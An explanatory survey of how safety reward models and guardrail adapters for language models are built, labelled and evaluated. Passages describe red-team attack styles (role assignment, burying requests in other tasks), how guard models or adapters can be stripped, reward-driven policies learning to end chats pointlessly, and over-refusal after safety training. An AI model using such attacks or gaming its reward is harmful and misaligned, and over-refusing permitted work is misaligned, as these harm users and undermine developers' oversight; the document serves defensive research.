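# Safety reward models and guardrail adapters for language models

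## What these defences are and the parts they are built from

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training on web text teaches a model to continue documents but not to decline dangerous requests, so developers add safety measures before they release it. A model-stage defence is a safety measure that changes the weights or extra parameters attached to them.

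A safety reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for safety alone, which developers use as a training signal. A guardrail adapter is a small set of trained parameters that developers attach to the model they want to make safer, called the base model, without changing that model's own weights. A detection adapter classifies text as safe or unsafe, while a response adapter changes the text that the model generates.

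### Between the training data and the filter

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field by stage in a model's life, from data to training to deployment. Model-stage defences belong to the middle stage, and research on the stages before and after explains why they are needed.

Developers can filter hazardous text out of the training data before training begins. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, rate this among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But a user can supply the missing knowledge through a search tool or a pasted document. Filtering also seems to work better against complex behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text, according to evidence cited in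 *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

A guard model is a separate classifier, downstream of the main model, that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a typical example, takes a prompt and a finished response and gives a binary verdict. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) points out that Llama Guard 3 has no influence on how the main model generates its text. Because the guard model is separate, a developer can replace it without retraining anything else. However, it requires running a second model, and anyone who has a copy of the main model's weights can leave the guard model out.

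The main advantage of a model-stage defence is that it travels with the model, but it is not permanent. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and a person with the files can delete an adapter as easily as a guard model. The usual advice is therefore to use several layers of defence together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing use of safety-trained models with input and output filters, and adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

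The terminology in this area is inconsistent. In much of the literature, "guardrail" means a separate filter. *RSafe* (2025), for example, uses it for toxicity classifiers and blocking mechanisms at the point of use. *AISafetyLab* (2025), a software toolkit, divides defences into training-time and inference-time ones. An adapter doesn't fit neatly into either category, because developers train it in advance but can switch it on or off while the model runs. It is therefore clearer to classify defences by what they act on than by when they act.

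### Signal and storage

Reinforcement learning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) involve separate decisions, though lists of safety methods often present them as alternatives. Reinforcement learning concerns where the training signal comes from and how training uses it, while LoRA concerns where the learned change is stored. A developer has to decide both, and any of the signals below can be used with or without LoRA.

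| Source of the signal | Change stored in all the weights | Change stored in an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Fine-tune the whole model on written refusals and safe answers | Train only a LoRA on those refusals and answers |
| Preference pairs | Update every weight so that the safer answer in each pair becomes relatively more likely | Make the same comparison but update only a LoRA |
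| Safety reward model | Reinforcement learning on the whole model, as with Llama 2-Chat, for which Meta trained separate safety and helpfulness reward models | Reinforcement learning against a safety score that updates only a LoRA |

Full safety fine-tuning covers the whole middle column of the grid. A detection adapter falls outside the grid because it learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe and does not change the model's answers.

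The right-hand column describes ordinary practice. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that LoRA is common in both kinds of training. A review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), describes an experiment on LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, in which reinforcement learning through LoRA matched or slightly beat training all the weights, while using far less memory. This shows that reinforcement learning works through LoRA, but the reward represented general human preference, so the method may not work equally well for safety.

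In practice, the two choices are not wholly independent. Reinforcement learning usually uses a much smaller learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, and researchers know little about how the choice of signal affects the small update that LoRA stores. A recipe tuned for one combination of choices may need retuning for another.

### How each signal trains a model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and the answers they want, then adjust the model's parameters to make each answer more probable, token by token. A safety example might pair a request for malware with a refusal that offers help in securing a network. The method is simple and usually comes first, but the resulting model can perform badly on inputs unlike its training examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a street-navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues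 in which the test switched from compass directions to left and right. Supervised fine-tuning cut accuracy per step on the switched version from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. Refusing harmful requests is a very different task from navigation, but poor generalisation is a concern there too, because attackers look for phrasings that the training examples missed.

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. People often find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones. To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

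P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so comparing pairs of answers can show that one is safer than the other without showing that either is safe.

Reinforcement learning uses the score more actively. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy towards higher-scoring answers. The standard objective is to maximise

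average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's. In practice, developers subtract β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each answer's reward. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start pays a charge of about 0.23. The charge exists because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. A policy that drifts too far can collect high scores for answers that no human rater would choose. A larger β keeps the policy nearer its starting point and slows the gain in reward.

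Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, they generate several answers to each prompt, keep the ones with the highest reward scores, and run supervised fine-tuning on them.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form:

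π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising term that nobody can afford to compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

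loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. It requires no sampling.

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO-based training on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. Later comparisons reviewed by Lambert found it slightly worse than reinforcement learning, although Lambert also holds that the data often matters far more than the algorithm. One plausible reason for the gap is that ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, whereas a reward model can score whatever the policy is producing now. Another is that DPO's loss rewards only the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely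 as long as the rejected one falls further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to behaviour that appears in neither answer, which would be a concern for safety developers.

### What LoRA stores

Full fine-tuning produces a new copy of every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each chosen weight matrix W and learning a correction built from two thin matrices:

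W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. Here r is the rank (not the reward), a small number that limits how many independent directions the correction can have. The constant α sets the correction's scale. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model at the start of training.

B holds d × r numbers and A holds r × k, so there are r(d + k) trainable parameters. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. The share for a whole model depends on the rank and on which matrices receive a correction. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, at rank 4, and the file they had to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would then take about 354 gigabytes,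 including the shared base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. This saves training memory and storage, but running the model still requires the whole base model.

Developers can keep the correction separate or add it to W after training. Merging removes any extra delay when the model runs, but the safety change is then always on, as in a fully fine-tuned model. Developers can turn an unmerged LoRA on or off for each request.

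Adapters can also use designs other than LoRA. For instance, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built adapters that run beside the base model and read its internal activations without altering them (*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*).

### How researchers measure the result

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that obtain a harmful answer. Lower is better, but the figure means little without the number of attempts allowed and the judge used to classify answers as harmful. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten attempts could still carry out prompt injection, a way of slipping hostile instructions into a model's input, about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would produce that figure. Two papers that allow different numbers of attempts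 can therefore report very different rates for the same model.

A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. The over-refusal rate detects this by measuring the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, often because they resemble harmful ones. Safety training can also lower a model's scores on ordinary tests of mathematics, coding or following instructions. This drop in general ability is called the alignment tax.

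The usual measure for anything that outputs a score, such as a guard model or a detection adapter, is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores as more harmful than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

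AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many flags will be false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. For example, a detector might catch 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones at its chosen cut-off. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, more than 19 in 20 of its flags will be false alarms.

Four public benchmarks supply many of the test prompts:

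- HarmBench tests how often automated attacks draw harmful behaviour from a model, under one common procedure.
- StrongREJECT tests whether a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat safety training, obtains an answer that is of real use for harm, and gives little credit to vague or wrong ones.
- JailbreakBench tests jailbreaks and defences on a fixed set of harmful requests, with harmless requests on matching topics.
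- XSTest tests for exaggerated caution, using safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

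## Collecting safety labels

A safety reward model learns from labels, which are judgements by people or other models about how safe an answer is. The developer first has to choose what to ask the labellers, and "which answer is better?" is a poor question, although it is the obvious one.

### One question or two

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B is complete and well organised. A labeller focused on helpfulness will prefer B and one focused on harm will prefer A, without either misreading the instructions. Each label therefore reflects how that labeller weighed help against harm, and a reward model trained on thousands of such labels learns a blend of those trade-offs. The developer can't later use these labels to make the model slightly more cautious,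 because the data doesn't show which of them were about caution.

Asking labellers about helpfulness and harmlessness separately removes the conflict, because they can choose B as the more helpful answer and A as the less harmful one. They also label each answer individually, marking A as safe and B as unsafe. The developer can then decide during training how much each signal should count.

Labellers find it hard to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the instructions have to be explicit. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) told labellers to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so a more practical crime plan counts as more helpful. For harmlessness, a bare refusal is safe, but an answer that adds guidance or legal facts ranks higher. Without that last rule, the ranking could teach a model to refuse and add nothing.

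Separate questions about helpfulness and safety also seem to produce more consistent labels than a single question about overall preference. Dai and colleagues tried both methods on answers from the first round of their project. Labellers agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, but on 61.65% of overall preferences. The researchers checked a tenth of the labels, and their approval rate was at least 90% for separate labels but below 80% for overall ones.

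### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

Researchers at Peking University built two public datasets this way, BeaverTails and its successor *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), and other groups still train on both.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 16,851 | about 44,600 |
| Prompt–answer pairs with a safety verdict | 99,734 distinct pairs, 333,963 labels | about 265,000 |
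| Comparisons between answers | 361,903 | about 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | none | minor, moderate, severe |
| Labellers | about 70 people | about 28 people, with suggestions from GPT-4 |

Labellers worked on BeaverTails in two stages. They first checked each prompt and answer together against the 14 categories, which range from hate speech to animal abuse, and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. A pair with a dangerous question therefore counts as safe if the answer removes the risk. Labellers then ranked several answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, with every safe answer above every unsafe one. The project had begun with a single stage, and the researchers rejected every batch from the first two weeks. People disagreed about whether a factual error counts as harm, and about how an assistant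 should handle subjects such as gun control. Splitting the task raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

In the finished dataset, labellers agreed on 81.68% of safety verdicts but only 62.39% of helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of harmlessness rankings. These figures look worse still after an allowance for luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, makes that allowance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

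A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Labellers marked about 55% of BeaverTails pairs unsafe, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Correcting for that gives a kappa of roughly 0.63 for the safety verdicts. The verdicts are much more reliable than the harmlessness rankings, where random guessing would give 50% agreement and kappa is roughly 0.22.

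For PKU-SafeRLHF, labellers also gave single overall preferences, so Ji, Hong and colleagues could compare the two methods in training. They started from three small models, Alpaca1 to Alpaca3, built on successive generations of Meta's Llama. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the trained model beat the model it started from, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, two labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, one label | PKU-SafeRLHF, two labels |
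|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained with two labels beat models trained with one in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. But the one-label models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, while the two-label models were trained with Safe RLHF, which treats safety as a constraint. An earlier comparison by Ji, Liu and colleagues also changed the algorithm along with the labels, so neither experiment shows how much of the gain came from the labels. The labeller agreement that Dai and colleagues measured is more direct evidence.

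Splitting BeaverTails at random can also put copies of the same prompt–answer pair in both the training and test sets. If a pair appears in three rows and a random 10% of rows go to the test set, any test row has a 99% chance (1 − 0.1²) of having at least one of its two copies in training. The test score then partly reflects memorization. Removing the copies isn't enough, because each prompt has about six different answers, so all the rows for a prompt should go to the same side of the split. One warning sign of a leaky split is a test score that falls sharply on data from another source.

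### Which prompts to include

A training set needs ordinary requests, borderline requests and red-team prompts, which people or models write to provoke harmful answers. Both public datasets are weighted heavily towards red-team prompts. BeaverTails took its opening questions from existing collections of them. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts for PKU-SafeRLHF, under instructions to break a stated safety guideline at each of three levels of severity. A model then added a plausible backstory to some of the questions, such as a factory owner's complaint about fees before a question about dumping waste.

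Instructions like these don't produce harmless prompts that look dangerous. If alarming words nearly always come with a refusal in the training data, a model can learn to refuse any prompt that contains them. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF with several algorithms. DPO and a safety-focused variant, SafeDPO, made the models much safer, but the models also wrote worse answers and refused more harmless prompts on XSTest and a similar test, OR-Bench. The shortage of harmless lookalikes is a plausible cause, but the choice of algorithm also matters, since two others caused less over-refusal on the same data. The remedy on the data side is to add lookalike prompts and mark the full answer as the better one.

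The right mix of prompts also changes as the model improves. Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds and adjusted the prompts before each one, combining prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model now handled well, safety prompts it still failed, and new red-team prompts. The first round relied mainly on public datasets. By the second round the model handled many of those prompts well, so the researchers attacked the latest version themselves and added the prompts that worked. They kept a tenth of each round's red-team prompts for evaluation.

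The successful attacks exposed weaknesses that the public prompts had missed. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but then discussed knives and guns. Other attacks worked by assigning the model a role, asking for the advantages of something harmful, or hiding the request inside another task. For instance, the model could write a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official.

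### Which answers to label

Labellers can only compare answers that differ. For the first release of BeaverTails, Ji, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt from Alpaca-7B at a high temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random but also produces gibberish. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the team generated one answer and then ten more candidates, kept the three least similar to the first, discarded garbled text and chose one of the remainder at random to complete the pair. The resulting dataset had 32% less garbled or unclear text than BeaverTails.

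Dai and colleagues instead sampled three to six answers per prompt from the latest version of the model in training. k answers give k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so three answers give three pairs and six give fifteen. More importantly, the labels describe what the model currently writes. If the answers come from a much weaker model, a reward model may learn to recognise crude harm but misjudge a fluent answer that buries one dangerous step in sensible advice.

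The BeaverTails results in the table above fit this worry. Training on BeaverTails worked best on harmlessness for Alpaca1, the kind of model that wrote the dataset's answers, and clearly less well for the two newer models. PKU-SafeRLHF, which includes answers from all three, shows no such drop. But Alpaca3 did better than Alpaca2, so a gap in model strength can't be the whole explanation. The datasets also differ in other ways. A direct check is to sample a few hundred answers from the current policy, have people label them, and see whether the reward model is less accurate on these than on its original test set.

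### Comparisons, verdicts and grades

Comparisons alone can mislead when both answers are harmful. One PKU-SafeRLHF prompt asks how to hack a government database and steal classified information. Both answers recommend targeted phishing emails and are labelled unsafe, at the severe level, but one still ranks above the other. Training on this pair with DPO pushes the model towards a harmful answer. Developers can use binary verdicts to catch such cases. As Cherednichenko and Klypa explain, SafeDPO reverses a pair if the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards it if both are unsafe.

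Severity grades record how serious a harm is, which a binary label does not. In PKU-SafeRLHF, people can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm needs professional or government intervention, and severe harm threatens whole groups and calls for national or international resources. For privacy, the examples are accidentally revealing a friend's contact details (minor), disclosing someone's health records (moderate), and leaking millions of people's records (severe). Counting harm categories cannot replace grading because, as Ji, Liu and colleagues noted, an answer flagged for several categories is not necessarily worse than an answer flagged for one.

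A single scale can combine the safe-or-unsafe verdict with the grade. The image-and-text dataset in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses seven points, with harmful answers scored from −1 to −3 and the rest from 0 upwards. But finer grades are harder to apply consistently. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), human annotators and a language model scored answers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi under the same written safety policy. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81 to 0.84 on whether an answer was safe, and lower on the graded scale. A sensible compromise is to label every answer safe or unsafe and grade only the unsafe ones.

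### People or a model with a written policy

For PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 suggested labels with reasons, which people then accepted or changed, and carried out the first quality inspection. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the crowdworkers. These figures are weaker evidence of GPT-4's accuracy than they appear, because annotators who have seen a model's suggestion are no longer independent of it.

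Two recent studies with small samples suggest that a model with clear rules can label general harms about as consistently as an extra person. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked 90 answers against stated rules. The model agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared severity scores on 80 examples and found that the correlation for final answers was 0.82 between models and people, and 0.78 between people.

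*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Different models also often disagreed about the same input. For mental-health counselling, *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model with two experts and found raw agreement of 77.9% to 86.8%, but a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39. Raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, two raters who each call 90% of answers harmful at random will still agree 82% of the time.

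The direction of labeling errors matters as much as their number, because random mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset, while a reward model trained on consistently biased labels will learn the bias. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had labeled safe and 100 that it had labeled unsafe. Overall agreement was 93%, but humans judged 13 of the "safe" answers harmful and only one of the "unsafe" answers harmless.

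Some disagreement between labels comes from differences in the rules. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports relabelling PKU-SafeRLHF examples under a stricter policy. Labels changed mainly where an answer gave relevant facts in a neutral tone, which the original labellers had accepted but the new policy treated as assistance. More labellers would not have settled these cases, because both sets of labels were right under their own rules. The BeaverTails instructions contain many such choices. For example, they class strong political opinions as unsafe but accept a wrong account of a historical event if it has no bearing on safety, law or morality. Ji, Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their labellers came from similar cultural backgrounds.

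Written rules make labels easier to revise. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) uses models to relabel BeaverTails conversations under stricter and looser policies (see the next section). For a developer with a limited budget, human labels are probably most useful in specialist fields, on borderline cases, and on a random sample of the answers that a model has labeled safe.

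## Training the model that scores safety

A safety reward model usually starts as a copy of a chat model. The copy's final layer, the next-token head, converts the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace it with a scalar head, which converts the same state into a single number. They keep the rest of the network, so the reward model starts with the chat model's knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the policy, the model whose responses it scores, could give high scores to invented facts.

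The developer then runs the model on both answers in a labelled pair and adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where r_chosen is the score of the answer that labellers preferred (here, the safer one). Without m, this is the Bradley–Terry probability turned into a loss. The optional margin m sets how far apart the two scores should be.

Suppose the safer answer scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Subtracting a margin of 1 from the gap gives σ(−0.2) = 0.45 and a loss of 0.80. The slope of the loss also increases in magnitude from 0.31 to 0.55, so training pushes the scores apart harder even though the model already ranks the pair correctly.

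### Llama 2-Chat's two reward models

Meta used this recipe for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. It based the margins on labellers' ratings of how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-step scale from "significantly" to "negligibly". In tests on the helpfulness model, the largest margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but overall accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and PPO can be sensitive to such shifts.

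Meta kept its safety and helpfulness models separate because a single model would have to pick the better answer to a prompt and also tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. The separation wasn't total. The safety model learned from 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons, and the helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe. Meta then tested each model on both kinds of comparison:

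| | Accuracy on safety pairs | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reward model | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness reward model | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The safety model was not much better than chance at judging helpfulness, but the helpfulness model was almost as accurate as the safety model at judging safety. On overall accuracy, using separate models therefore seems to help more with helpfulness than with safety. The benefit for safety looks larger on the pairs that labellers found clearest, where the safety model was wrong on 5.7% and the helpfulness model on 10.1%.

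The safety reward model's accuracy was only 64.5% overall because most of Meta's safety pairs did not set a safe answer against an unsafe one. On the 18% that did, the model was right 94.3% of the time. In the rest, both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and accuracy was below 60%.

Meta also added a classification loss, which trained the safety model to score safe and unsafe answers on opposite sides of a fixed threshold. The model trained on comparisons alone put 73.0% of unsafe answers on the correct side, and adding the loss raised that to 90.4%. Ranking accuracy rose only slightly, from 63.7% to 64.5%.

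### A cost model with a fixed zero

Dai and colleagues made that boundary part of the definition of their cost model, in which higher scores mean more harm. For each pair, let y_h be the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an answer that labellers marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. The loss is

loss = −log σ(C(y_h) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_h · C(y_h)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

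The comparison term is the same as before, but with the direction reversed. The two sign terms penalise the model for giving a harmful answer a cost below zero or a safe answer a cost above zero.

This fits the Bradley–Terry model if we imagine an answer with a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Every harmful answer should rank as more harmful than this imaginary answer, and every safe one as less harmful. The sign terms represent these comparisons without requiring anyone to write the imaginary answer.

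For example, suppose the model assigns a cost of 2 to burglary instructions and −1 to a refusal. The comparison term is 0.05, the sign terms are 0.13 and 0.31, and the total loss is 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged but raises the refusal's sign term to 2.13 and the total loss to 2.18. Training therefore pushes the refusal's cost back below zero. If both answers are harmful, the sign terms push both costs above zero, while the comparison term keeps the more harmful answer's cost higher.

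Across three rounds of training, the cost model ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly. It put 95.6% of answers on the correct side of zero in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The harder red-team prompts in the later rounds may explain the drop. The fixed zero matters in the next stage, where Dai and colleagues limit the policy's average cost.

### How large the scoring model needs to be

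During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every answer the policy samples, so a smaller reward model saves a lot of computing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large training run at Meta that used reward models of different sizes. The policy, a version of Llama 3, and the helpfulness reward model each had 70 billion parameters, while the safety reward model had only 8 billion. Expert annotators supplied the safety model's training pairs, which came from adversarial prompts and harmful answers.

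A third model, also 8B, predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji. The researchers trained it on a million answers from Meta's chatbot. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share of such examples to 10%. The model tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users seldom put hearts on refusals. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward model to counteract the bias.

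Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and raised the weight on heart reactions from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.3. In live tests, heart reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, but the safety score fell by a similar amount in both cases. At the higher weight, the policy also learned to end conversations for no reason, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

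The run shows that an 8B safety model can work beside a 70B policy, but Han and colleagues tried only one size, so a larger one might still help. Spotting a harmful answer may be easier than judging a long piece of reasoning, which would justify the difference in size. But in earlier experiments for Llama 2-Chat, Meta found that larger reward models were generally more accurate for the same amount of data. The loss in safety might equally have come from the weight of 0.3 as from the safety model's size.

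### A reward model that reads the safety policy

The scoring models described so far all have one set of rules built into their weights. When the rules change, the developer has to collect new labels and retrain the model. Jiang and colleagues presented the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It instead takes the written safety policy as input, along with the conversation and the latest answer, and scores the answer under that policy.

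CSRM is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it keeps its next-token head. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe":

g = log(P(safe) / P(unsafe))

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 1.39, and equal probabilities give 0. This makes one network both a classifier and a reward model.

The main difficulty is getting the model to score by the safety policy rather than by a general notion of harm. Jiang and colleagues did this in two ways, both of which reused real conversations and changed the rules applied to them.

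**Adding and removing categories.** Earlier guard models trained on policies with some categories deleted at random, which can turn an unsafe example into a safe one but never the reverse. For CSRM, a reasoning model also proposed two new categories for each conversation, one that the conversation would violate and one that it would not. For example, a story in which friends share a bottle of wine breaks no rule in an ordinary safety policy, but adding a ban on alcohol makes it unsafe. Adding a ban on gambling leaves its label unchanged.

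**Varying the strictness of a category.** A language model listed the kinds of violation within a category, such as severed body parts under violence, and sorted them by severity. It then wrote a series of guidelines, each meant to be stricter than the one before, that forbade the worst few kinds and allowed the rest. The model sometimes didn't follow the researchers' instructions, and a guideline meant to be looser could catch more conversations than a stricter one.

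The researchers therefore tested each pair of guidelines on real conversations. They took the conversations that a classifier marked unsafe under the lenient guideline and counted how many it also marked unsafe under the strict one. If the strict guideline really is stricter, nearly all should be. They kept the pair only if the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on this proportion, an exact 95% confidence limit, was above 0.95. Even with no exceptions, a pair needs at least 59 conversations to pass. Still, when two of the researchers checked 100 of the surviving pairs by hand, they agreed with the intended order in 85% of cases.

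Training combines two losses, with a weight of 0.1 to balance them:

classification loss = −log P(correct label)

ranking loss = −log σ(g(lenient) − g(strict) − m)

The ranking loss compares the scores of one answer under two safety policies, whereas an ordinary reward model's loss compares two answers. The answer should get a higher safety score under the more lenient policy. The paper's formula has the two terms in the opposite order, which would train the model to do the reverse. This appears to be a mistake, since the reported scores are higher under lenient policies. The model was trained on about 640,000 classification examples and 280,000 pairs, without any new human labels.

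Adding a margin made the results worse. In a smaller version built on a 2B Qwen3 model, raising the margin, m, from 0 to 1 cut F1 on unfamiliar safety policies from 0.890 to 0.757. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to their filter, which identifies the stricter guideline but not how much stricter it is, so any fixed margin is arbitrary. Meta's labellers, by contrast, had rated the size of each difference. Without a margin, the 2B version came within 0.06 of the 8B model's F1 on the same test.

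### What the policy-reading model learned

The main test of how CSRM handles unfamiliar rules was CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with safety policies for five imaginary clients, including a game studio, a public prosecutor and a publisher of children's books for Arab readers. CSRM reached an F1 of 0.946, and the best of the other models, Google's guard model ShieldGemma-9B, reached 0.869. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe answers that the model flags).

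CSRM's lead was smaller on DynaBench, a benchmark of long custom rule lists, where it scored 0.758 against 0.734 for the plain Llama model it started from. On BeaverTails, whose categories are familiar, a 30B reasoning model scored 0.931 and CSRM scored 0.911. CSRM therefore helps mostly with following unusual rules.

Jiang and colleagues also retrained the model without parts of the method:

| Training data | F1 on CoSApien | F1 on DynaBench | Calibration error on BeaverTails | Accuracy in ranking strictness pairs |
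|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.946 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 78.2% |
| No category changes | 0.815 | 0.692 | 0.049 | 76.2% |
| No category changes or strictness pairs | 0.824 | 0.668 | 0.056 | 58.3% |

The category changes account for nearly all the gain on CoSApien, while the strictness pairs account for the gain in ranking. The ranking gain is less impressive because the researchers built the ranking test with the same procedure as the training pairs. But adding the strictness pairs to the bare version also raised accuracy on pairs from Dai and colleagues' human-labelled data, from 66.1% to 76.6%.

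A safety score is calibrated if, among answers that the model rates 80% likely to be safe, about 80% really are. Calibration is separate from ranking, since squaring every probability would leave the order of the answers and the AUROC unchanged but turn an accurate 80% into 64%. The calibration column shows the error, which is roughly the average distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency. An error of 0.017 therefore means that the model was off by less than two percentage points on average. Llama Guard 3 had an error of 0.119 on the same data.

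Calibration matters in reinforcement learning because developers usually combine the safety score with a helpfulness score. If a policy becomes slightly more helpful but slightly less safe, the safety score must fall by the right amount.

Jiang and colleagues credit the strictness pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but their results give this claim mixed support. On BeaverTails and CoSApien, results worsened more when the category changes were removed than when the strictness pairs were then removed too. On WildGuardMix, only the strictness pairs helped.

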